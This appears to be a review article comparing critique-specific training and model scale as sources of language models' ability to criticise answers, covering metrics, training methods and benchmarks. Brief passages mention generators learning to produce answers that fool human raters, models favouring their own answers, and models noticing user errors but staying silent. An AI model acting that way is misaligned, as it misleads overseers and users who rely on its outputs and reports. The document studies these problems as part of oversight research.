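# Critique-specific training and model scale as sources of critique ability in language models

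## What a critic model does and how its skill is measured

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it and writes a critique, a text pointing out what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator, but it can also come from a person or from the critic itself. A judge model is similar, but it returns a verdict, a score or a preference between two answers, with or without written reasons. Much of the research on critics tests judge models because a verdict is far easier to check than a critique.

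A model's skill at criticism can come from its general ability or from training specifically for criticism. Every language model starts with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model, often billions of them) until it predicts a very large body of text. Someone who wants a critic can then instruct a large general model to criticise, or train a model further for that task. Some researchers hold that this further training lets a small model criticise as well as a large one. Others think the skill comes mostly from general ability and so depends mainly on the model's size. A third view is that the benefits of size and training add up.

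Critics matter most where people cannot easily check a model's output themselves. Developers train generators partly on human ratings, and a rater who misses an error rewards it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that a generator could learn to write answers that look good to the rater but are systematically flawed. It also found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries with a critic's help. Critics also matter because there can be so much output to check. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of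 people judging with AI assistance, concluded that it is hard to meaningfully help someone who already sees the output of a system known to be usually right.

### Four skills and their measures

Suppose a model's solution to a physics problem is wrong because step 4 divides by the mass twice. A critic can say that the solution is flawed, point to step 4, explain that the second division is the mistake, and advise the generator to remove it and recompute the later steps. A critic may succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others, so each needs its own measure.

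The usual measures of a critic's verdict alone are recall, the share of flawed answers it flags, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are flawed. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. *CriticBench* (2024), a test set for critique and correction, scores critiques this way. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) scores judge models by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected.

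Scoring a critic on where it locates an error requires a rule for what counts as correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a work on finding errors in mathematics papers, uses two such rules. "Inclusive" grading accepts a predicted location if it is the true location or lies inside it, while "strict" grading accepts it only if both are at the same level of the proof. Evaluators must also choose which errors the critic should find. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate whole proofs instead of stopping at the first error. Model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip well before the step that invalidates them, and a critic that stops at the slip misses the more important error.

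A critic's explanation is harder to grade than its verdict, and grading it lowers scores. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scores the verdict first and then, for flawed solutions, uses a judge model to check whether the critic named the same error as a human expert. Kong and colleagues did something similar with 888 proofs. When the reasons and location also had to be right, the average share of invalid proofs that models properly rejected fell by 12.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model on this stricter measure, it fell from 70.6% to 55.8%. In *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators found the same gap in critiques from *CriticBench*. Of all critiques, 81.3% had the right verdict, but 26.0% had the right verdict and were still of low quality, so about a third of the critiques that would pass on verdict alone were poor. Another 14.6% of all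 critiques were good but had the wrong verdict.

Precision and recall can also be computed over the individual claims in a critique. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split each critique into its smallest self-contained statements. Precision is the share of these that are true, and recall is the share of statements in a reference critique that the tested critique states or implies. A critique with five statements, four of them true, that covers three of the six points in the reference has a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 62%. The method's weak spot is the reference, which Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write because expert critiques are expensive. Finding a real flaw that the reference omits adds nothing to recall. Long critiques that cover many points also tend to get higher recall-like ratings, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) notes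 about its own human raters.

Advice has the most practical test, which is to give the critique to a model, let it revise the answer, and see whether the new answer is right. Tang and colleagues measure critiques this way on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines good feedback as including helpful suggestions as well as flaws. An experiment in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports including suggestions. The researchers took expert critiques of video captions, damaged them in controlled ways, and trained a model on each version. With intact critiques, the model's captions scored 18.2 on a measure of overlap with reference captions. The score fell to 13.4 when the suggested fix was deleted, 12.5 when a needed correction was left out, and 12.1 when a wrong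 correction was put in.

Success after revision is also a flawed measure of a critic's skill, because it depends on the reviser too. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied the critic and the reviser separately on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that were rated higher, but on average the revised texts improved only slightly more. Larger revisers made clearly better use of identical critiques. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing critics of 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger critic detected more errors, but the end result hardly changed.

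The score can also overstate a critic's skill. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) attached critics to coding agents, models that fix software through a series of commands. The agent solved 32 of 50 tasks when the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, could suggest concrete code, and 22 when it could give only high-level advice. But in 23 of the 50 tasks where the critic could suggest code, the agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic, which Gandhi and colleagues call "backseat driving". Such a high score reflects the critic's ability to solve the task as much as its ability to criticise.

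### A worked example

Take 100 answers, 40 of them flawed. A strict critic flags nearly everything: 38 of the flawed answers and 38 of the 60 sound ones. A lenient critic flags 12 flawed answers and 3 sound ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Measure | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of right verdicts) | 60% | **69%** |
| Recall | **95%** | 30% |
| Precision | 50% | **80%** |
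| F1 | **65.5%** | 43.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | **65.8%** | 62.5% |

The lenient critic scores higher on accuracy and precision, and the strict critic scores higher on everything else. Accuracy is an especially poor measure here because a program that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also reach 60%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

F1 also depends on whether it measures detection of flawed answers or correct ones. The table uses flawed answers, as *CriticBench* does, while Recchia and colleagues use correct solutions. Under their convention, the same verdicts give the strict critic 52.4% and the lenient critic 78.6%, which reverses the ranking. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 10 in 100 answers were flawed and each critic still flagged flawed and correct answers at the same rates, precision would drop to about 14%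 for the strict critic and 40% for the lenient one, while recall and balanced accuracy would not change. A critic that is precise on a test set full of errors may therefore raise mostly false alarms on a good generator's output.

Real judge models differ in the same way. In Kong and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 66.9% and rejected 65.0%. Claude's two rates have a slightly higher ordinary mean, 67.2 to 66.0. Kong and colleagues report the harmonic mean, which is lower when the two rates are further apart, and GPT-5.2 leads on that measure by 65.9 to 54.4.

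The best measure depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues define a flag's value as the chance that it is right times the saving, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose checking a flag takes two minutes and a false alarm wastes three more. If a caught flaw saves six minutes, the strict critic loses half a minute per flag and the lenient one gains 2.2. If a caught flaw saves twenty minutes, the strict critic saves 494 minutes over the whole batch and the lenient one saves 201. OpenAI tuned its deployed reviewer toward precision, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. For checks during a generator's training, however, Trębacz and colleagues recommend catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerating false alarms.

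### Ways to obtain a critic

Prompting needs no training. The user gives a general model the question, the answer and instructions for criticising it. The wording of those instructions matters a great deal. Naik and colleagues tried three grading prompts on proofs of olympiad problems, and a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. They also combined twelve prompt calls, accepting a proof only if at least eight of them accepted it. This raised the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. Almost any trained critic can therefore look good when compared with a carelessly prompted model.

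Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example critiques. The examples can be written by people or by a stronger model, in which case the method is called distillation and the stronger model is the teacher. Gandhi and colleagues let a coding agent work on practice tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6 comment on its progress every few steps, and trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to produce the same comments. The students learned the teacher's error categories better than its judgement about what to do next. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of the teacher critiques gave advice that was both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student critiques.

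Preference training uses comparisons between critiques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's rankings are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the critic. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which was trained this way on code with bugs that people had inserted. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better critique relative to the worse one. Gandhi and colleagues used DPO as a second stage. Their 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and a judge model picked the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. The judge was again Claude Opus 4.6, so both stages trained the critic toward the same model's standards.

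With an outcome reward, no one has to supply or rank critiques. The critic writes several, a program checks the result of each, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful critiques more likely. The program may check whether the critic's verdict is correct or whether a revised answer passes its tests, and these two rewards teach somewhat different skills. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of models that build web pages, reports that critics trained only to tell good pages from bad and critics trained only to help revision both did worse than the full method. Which of the two did better varied by benchmark. Where no program can check the result, as in the writing tasks of Kim and colleagues, a judge model has to score the revision, so the judge's accuracy limits the quality of the reward.

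### What "scale" means, and three comparisons

Scale most often means the number of parameters. It can also mean the computation used in pretraining, which can differ widely between models of equal size. Saunders and colleagues use "model scale" to mean a model's prediction error after fine-tuning, because their models were not directly comparable in size. The amount of reasoning text a model writes before it answers is a separate quantity, although it also requires computation. Naik and colleagues varied only this amount and found that more reasoning made the same judge model more consistent from one run to the next. Developers of many commercial models publish neither the size nor the training computation, so calling these models "larger" is often an inference from price and performance.

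Claims about training and scale rest on three different comparisons. The first is between a trained critic and its base model, the same model before critique training, and it measures what the training added. In Gandhi and colleagues' results, the coding agent GLM-4.7-Flash solved 21.6% of a set of real software problems alone, 29.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 35.8% with the same critic after training. Of the 14.2-point gain over working alone, 8.2 points came from adding the untrained critic and 6 from training it. Without the untrained baseline, the whole gain could be wrongly credited to training.

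Comparing a small trained critic with a large prompted one tests whether training can replace scale for a given task. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the success rate was 14.4% with the trained 4-billion-parameter critic and 26.8% with a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, so training did not make up for the smaller size here. Even if the two had tied, the large model might have done better with a better prompt or with critique training of its own.

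Testing that last point requires comparing a large trained critic with the same model when it is only prompted, which shows whether training still helps at that size. Such tests are expensive, and it is easy to change something besides the training. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 reviewed code better once it could read the whole repository and run the code, and that dedicated training improved the reviewer further. Anyone who compared the trained reviewer with a GPT-5 that sees only the changed lines would credit training with what the tools contributed. To learn whether training adds more to small models than to large ones, a study needs to test both sizes with and without the training, on the same answers and with the same measure.

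## The case for training: small critics that match much larger models

A model criticising a solution only has to follow the steps it is given and notice where they go wrong, often by checking one short step at a time, while a model solving a hard problem has to find the steps itself. People who think training can replace scale therefore see finding flaws as a fairly narrow skill that a small model has room for. They think most models are poor at it because ordinary training rewards good answers and seldom rewards spotting bad ones. If they are right, a few thousand good examples should be enough to teach the skill, and a small model trained on them could match a much larger general model that is prompted but not trained for the task.

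### Shepherd and the first trained critics

An early attempt, Meta's *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2023), fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on about 8,000 critiques. Most came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 16 of the more serious Reddit forums. The researchers treated a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. They searched for phrases such as "disagree" and for replies after which the commenter had edited the answer, and used readers' votes to filter out bad critiques. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if it had outscored the answer. Another 1,317 critiques came from paid expert reviewers, who saw a correct answer beside the one they were criticising. At the quoted price of $8 each, these critiques cost about $10,500.

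Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the models' critiques of 352 answers in pairs. Shepherd's average win rate was 87% against Alpaca, 56% against ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 53% against SelFee. With human raters, the win rates were 72.4%, 49.6% and 59.7%, respectively. Shepherd, Alpaca and SelFee all start from LLaMA-7B. Alpaca's developers trained it to follow instructions in general, while SelFee's developers trained it on 178,000 examples of feedback and revision from ChatGPT.

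The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative about critique training, because the two models differ mainly in what they were trained to do. Alpaca praised nearly everything, and human raters found that most of its critiques misjudged the answer. The tie with ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shepherd wrote more critiques with very helpful suggestions but also misjudged more often whether an answer was correct. Shepherd did best on 52 Reddit questions too recent to be in either model's training data, where human raters preferred it to ChatGPT 66.3% of the time. But Reddit was one of the sources of Shepherd's training data.

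Three months later, in *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained critics on 8,865 GPT-4 critiques of Chinese-language answers. They measured how well each critic's scores correlated with human ratings when a reference answer was available. Training raised the correlation of a 6-billion-parameter model from 0.19 to 0.43, slightly above ChatGPT's 0.39. GPT-4, the best general model at the time, reached 0.63, and only a 66-billion-parameter version of the critic came close.

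### What ordinary training leaves out

Some direct evidence supports the claim that ordinary training neglects flaw-finding. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that alternates steps of mathematical reasoning with critiques of those steps. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and proper format raised the share of wrong answers caught to 21.2%. Rewarding the critiques as well doubled that share to 42.6%, but the model then accepted about 6% fewer of its correct answers.

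Much of the model's trouble was a bias toward approving its own answers. After fine-tuning, it called only 4% of its answers wrong, when 29% were. The critique reward raised the 4% to 21%. A modest amount of training can plausibly fix such a bias without a larger model. Even with the reward, however, the model missed more than half of its errors.

Rewarding correct answers can also leave one kind of error uncorrected. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model cites the wrong value from a table or skips a row it needs. Reinforcement learning on table questions raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.3% to 76.1%, but the share of its responses with these errors went from 17.6% to 19.3%. They conclude that citing data correctly is a separate capability.

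One likely reason is that many slips don't make the final answer wrong. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that contained a slip, 46.9% still ended in the correct answer, and a reward for correct answers reinforces the slip along with everything else in the response. This experiment concerns making errors rather than spotting them, so it supports critique training only indirectly. But it suggests that a critic that checks the citations themselves can provide a training signal that the final answer doesn't.

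### How many examples a critic needs

Yang and colleagues then trained such a critic from a 4-billion-parameter model. They used 2,000 labelled pieces of responses for supervised fine-tuning and another 5,712 for reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. The critic's F1 at detecting errors rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. It returns only a verdict, but that is enough to make a generator redo a faulty passage. On one set of table questions, using the critic this way raised a 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy from 54.8% to 61.7%. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the critic raised it to 66.7%, but that model was given the correct answers, which a critic normally lacks.

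Similarly, in coding, a small trained critic raised the success rate of all six agents that Gandhi and colleagues tested, by 5.6 to 16 points, and did better with each agent than the same critic without training.

In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how much data is enough. Their method, MultiCritique, which appeared in the paper's first version in October 2024, pools critiques from several models because a model trained on the critiques of only one also copies its mistakes. Four models, including GPT-4, criticise each answer point by point, giving each flaw's location, a description, its severity and a suggested fix. GPT-4 then reviews every point, drops or corrects the faulty ones and merges the rest into one critique. The resulting dataset has 32,100 examples covering 123 kinds of task.

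A second stage of preference training used pairs of better and worse critiques of the same answer. Four small models each revised the answer eight times with each critique, and a pair stayed in the data only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions. The table compares the resulting critic with prompted general models. F1 measures verdicts on *CriticBench*, and GPT-4 rated the written critiques on *CriticEval* from 1 to 10.

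| Model | Verdicts (F1) | Written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B before critique training | 24.7% | 3.73 |
| InternLM2-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 5.71 |
| InternLM2-7B after preference training | 75.7% | 6.07 |
| Llama3-8B, prompted | 70.7% | 5.04 |
| Qwen2-72B, prompted | 75.9% | 7.83 |
| Llama3-70B, prompted | 76.8% | 7.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 78.8% | 7.90 |

The trained 7-billion-parameter critic comes within about a point of models ten times its size on verdicts, but on written critiques it closes only around 70% of the initial gap to Llama3-70B. The claim that it approaches 70-billion-parameter models is therefore truer of its verdicts than of its explanations. The 51-point gain in F1 is also more than training can usually add, because InternLM2-7B started unusually low. Llama3-8B, with no critique training, scores only five points below the trained critic.

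The results on data favour training more. The critic's performance rose steadily with more examples and levelled off beyond about 12,000. With only 3,000 examples, which cost about $890 to produce, it beat models trained on 100,000 to 257,000 critiques from older collections. Among the older collections, too, larger ones did not reliably produce better critics. When Lan and colleagues trained the same base model on each, it reached an F1 of 67.8% with the 4,400 examples in Auto-J and 58.7% with the 257,000 in UltraFeedback.

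The quality of the examples seems to matter more than their number. When Lan and colleagues skipped the revision check on their preference pairs, the second stage of training lowered the score for written critiques to 4.84. In a separate comparison, pooling critiques made less difference, giving a score of 5.17 against 5.07 for critiques from GPT-4 alone. Training also did harm when Yang and colleagues made examples by inserting errors into responses by fixed rules. The resulting critic got worse at finding real errors in financial tables.

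### The Open Proof Corpus

The closest match between a small trained model and the largest general ones comes from mathematical proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen experts, all former International Mathematical Olympiad participants or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded the proofs as correct or incorrect. They counted a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a competition, which allows for a minor error. About 43% of the proofs passed.

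Two experts independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. A flawless judge model would therefore agree with the human labels only about 95% of the time.

Dekoninck and colleagues trained on 1,733 proofs and tested on 292 others, with no problem appearing in both sets. Their base model was R1-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger model R1. They trained it using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with an outcome reward. The model wrote ten evaluations of each proof, and each evaluation earned the reward if its verdict agreed with the human one.

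GRPO then compares each evaluation with the average of its group. Suppose an evaluation gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the expert and 0 otherwise, and seven of the ten agree. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each agreeing evaluation gets a score of (1 − 0.7) / 0.46, or about +0.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.7) / 0.46, or about −1.5. Training makes evaluations with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all ten verdicts are the same, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that proof, so it learns most from proofs on which its verdict still varies.

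The table shows how often judge models agreed with the human verdict on the 292 test proofs, in a single pass and by majority vote over five passes.

| Judge model | One pass | Majority vote | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | $118 |
| Grok-4 | 88.3% | 89.8% | $104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | $135 |
| **OPC-R1-8B (trained)** | **83.8%** | **88.1%** | – |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | $30 |
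| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% | $4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% | $28 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B (base model) | 70.7% | 71.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% | $28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | $20 |

In a single pass, the trained model scored 13.1 points above the base model, 1.6 below Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5 below GPT-5. With majority voting, it tied with Gemini and came within 2.7 points of GPT-5. The leading models' 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points, so their order is uncertain, but the gain over the base model is too large to be chance. Voting added 4.3 points to the trained model and 0.6 to the base model, which suggests that the trained model's remaining errors vary from run to run, while the base model repeats the same ones.

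Scale is easier to compare among the open models, because their sizes are known. The trained model scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which has almost thirty times as many parameters, and higher than R1, whose reasoning the trained model's base had learned to imitate. GPT-4.1 scored below 64%, the score a program would get by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. However, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, which may explain its low score better than a lack of practice at criticism.

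Another experiment bears on whether judging proofs is a separate skill from solving problems. Dekoninck and colleagues gave the judge models the official solution along with the proof, which should have helped a great deal if the models failed mainly because they could not solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and the trained model's by 0.7, while o3's rose by 2.8. The base model gained the most, 4.7 points, but even that was within the margin of error. Not knowing the solution was clearly not the main obstacle for most of these models, though a judge still needs enough mathematics to follow each step, and a sound proof may differ from the official one.

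The corpus also gives a reason to use a separate critic rather than have a model check itself. Three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were least accurate when judging their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the other models'. The models also rarely said when they could not solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of those were o3's.

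OPC-R1-8B is strictly a judge model, so its 88.1% score doesn't measure the quality of its written critiques or show that a small critic can match a large model at writing them. Training rewarded only the verdict, so an evaluation that rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason received the same reward as one that found the real error. The experts also wrote short justifications and marked some of the faulty sentences, which could support a reward for explanations, but the training used only their verdicts.

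Dekoninck and colleagues warn that the training and test proofs come from the same distribution, which may inflate the trained model's score. On undergraduate problems, the trained model keeps only part of its lead over the base model. The comparison also somewhat favors the trained model, because every judge received the same written grading rules but only the trained model had seen 1,733 examples of how these experts apply them.

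### Cost, open weights and reusable data

A small critic that falls slightly short of the best general model may still be the better choice because it can be cheaper to run. GPT-5 cost about 40 cents per proof on the test set, while an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a single good graphics card. However, Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, cost only 1.3 cents per proof and scored 3.5 points below the trained model with majority voting, so price is as much an argument for open models as for small ones.

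Training a critic also takes labor and money up front. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 experts and four weeks of grading. Lan and colleagues spent about $9,300 on access to commercial models to build their data, and ran the second stage of training on 48 GPUs. At 40 cents a proof, $9,300 would pay for GPT-5 to judge about 23,000 proofs. Someone with a few hundred answers to check is better off prompting a large model. Training a critic makes sense when it may have to judge millions of answers, as in automated code review or the training of a generator.

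Ke and colleagues give further reasons not to depend on a commercial model, including unstable service and the risk of leaking data. An organisation that runs its own critic does not have to send confidential code or medical records to another company. With open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, the critic also stays the same until its owner changes it. If a judge model changes halfway through a research project, earlier and later scores cannot be compared. Dekoninck and colleagues released their data and trained model.

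Critique data can be reused to train newer models. The examples that Lan and colleagues built cost an average of 29 cents each, against the $8 that Wang and colleagues paid for a human critique, and they worked on newer base models without any changes. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on these examples, reached an F1 of 79.0% on *CriticBench*, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo. Anyone with good critique data can thus get a better critic from each new generation of small models for little more than the price of the training run. But InternLM2-7B scored almost four points lower after training on the same examples. That difference came from the base model, so the result also depends partly on general ability.

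## The case for scale: critique as a product of general ability

People who think scale matters most argue that a critic is about as good as its underlying general model, whatever critiques it was trained on. To recognise an error, a model must know what is right or be able to work it out. It gets that knowledge mainly from pretraining and general training, which cover far more material than any collection of critiques. Training a small model on critiques therefore teaches it what a critique looks like but adds little to what it knows.

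Suppose an answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. A model that hasn't learned the safe dose will miss the error no matter how many critiques it was trained on. It may still fluently criticize the answer for lacking detail on side effects, and that may satisfy a reader who doesn't know the safe dose. A model that has learned the safe dose only has to be prompted to check the answer.

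Size matters in this argument only because it can improve general ability. A recent small model can have more knowledge and better reasoning ability than an old large one, so size comparisons are most informative between models from the same family, which have similar training.

### What a critic has to know

Models often judge an answer by first solving the problem themselves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in a study where 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, judged answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When a model's own solution was wrong, it tended to reject correct answers that differed from that solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved this kind of mistake.

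Models that solved more problems also judged answers better. The correlation between a model's success rate and its balanced accuracy as a judge was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the most capable judges. Zhou and colleagues also used judges to filter out wrong answers, but on the easiest and hardest problems GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. General ability thus helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, although the models tested are now well over a year old and stronger ones may do better on the hard problems.

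Judging proofs seems to depend less on having a solution than judging numerical problems does. Most of the judge models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested on competition proofs hardly improved when they also received the official solution, possibly because a proof has no final answer to compare. The judge has to follow the argument with or without a solution. On a numerical problem, it can just compare final answers, and its verdict then depends on whether its own answer is right.

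### Size and critique in the early tests

The claim that critique ability depends on model size goes back to early tests of prompted models. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, collected 3,000 answers to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). They asked models from the PaLM 2, LLaMA and Llama 2 families to analyse each answer and then call it correct or incorrect, and they scored only the verdict.

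Medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as random guessing on mathematics, code and TruthfulQA. Only the largest PaLM 2 model did clearly better on mathematics and TruthfulQA, and even it reached just 54% on code. Luo and colleagues concluded that critique is an emergent ability, one that appears only once models are large enough.

Luo and colleagues also had PaLM 2 models judge their own answers. Larger models were better at this in mathematics, but on TruthfulQA every size stayed near chance. They suggest that errors in mathematics are often slips that a model can catch on a second look, while a wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually comes from a false belief that also misleads the critique. This supports the idea that a critic needs to know what is right. It also shows that a larger model is no better at catching its own error if it still holds the same false belief.

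The test was unusually hard for small models. Luo and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers and favoured questions that models sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Apart from ChatGPT, which they included only for reference, the models had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Some of the near-chance results may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

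A year later, *CriticEval* tested chat models that could follow instructions, and critique scores rose with size in every model family. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade written critiques by comparing them with human-checked references, which counted as an 8 out of 10. They also measured the correlation between the critics' scores for answers and human scores.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Written critiques | Correlation with human scores |
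|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 / 14 / 72 | 4.05 / 4.81 / 5.57 | −0.08 / 0.14 / 0.43 |
| InternLM2 | 7 / 20 | 5.20 / 6.03 | 0.49 / 0.59 |
| Mistral | 7 / 8×7 | 4.70 / 5.31 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | 7 / 13 / 70 | 3.44 / 3.70 / 4.12 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.33 |

GPT-4 Turbo led with 7.84 and 0.64, but it had drafted the reference critiques that people then corrected, which may have raised its rating for written critiques.

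Size predicts critique ability much less well across model families. InternLM2-7B wrote better critiques than Llama 2 70B. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that accept images. It tests whether a model points out an error in the user's input without being asked, which the models failed to do about two thirds of the time. Scores within a family differed by less than 10 points across sizes, while gaps between families could exceed 30. These scores are weaker evidence about ability, because a model trained to go along with its users may notice an error and not mention it.

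Lan and colleagues also tested three critics that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, which itself scored 3.70 for written critiques. Auto-J scored 4.21, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 4.12. UltraCM matched the 70B model, and TigerScore scored 3.31, below the 13B model. At best, critique training raised scores about as much as a fivefold increase in size did, and in one case it seems to have lowered them.

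Small models have become much better since these tests, partly because many now reason at length before they answer. With a suitable prompt, a 35-billion-parameter model can judge olympiad proofs far better than chance, so the size thresholds from 2023 no longer hold. Comparisons within model families support the scale view better than any threshold does.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) provides a more direct link to pretraining. It measured how much models' answers improved when the models filtered them using their own verdicts. With nearly every method of checking, filtering gave no improvement for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, even though these models could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the relative improvement grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, but the absolute improvement did not, so these results only partly support the case for scale.

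### Imitation and style

The idea that fine-tuning teaches form more than substance draws on experiments with imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the imitators did no better than before training, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

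In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitator copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. A small critic could similarly learn to write confident critiques with neat lists of nonexistent flaws.

Gandhi and colleagues assumed a similar limit when they designed their coding critics. They trained the small models to give only high-level advice because they doubted that an 8-billion-parameter critic could also propose correct concrete actions. Even so, the critics gave correct and specific advice less than half as often as their teacher model.

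Imitation worked much better on a narrow task, however. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, its accuracy on questions of that type rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. How well imitation works for critics therefore depends largely on how narrow their task is. Some critique tasks are narrow, such as checking that an answer cites the right cell of a table, but criticising any answer on any subject is about as broad as answering any question, and few small critics have been shown to do it well. The MultiCritique critic, trained on a wide range of tasks, nearly matched much larger models on verdicts but remained well behind them on written critiques, as one would expect on the scale view.

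### A test on formal proofs

Recent evidence comes from proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same statement. It creates the incorrect proofs in five ways: changing one small detail, adding misleading comments to a failed proof, writing Python code instead of Lean, making a mistake typical of language models, and writing a long, elaborate proof that fails.

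In the pointwise test, a model scores a correct proof and an incorrect one separately and must give the correct one the higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a model that gives every proof the same score gets 0%. In the pairwise test, the model sees both proofs together and must pick the correct one in both orders, so random guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Type | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
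| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Trained judge | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B | Trained judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 39.8% | 27.6% |
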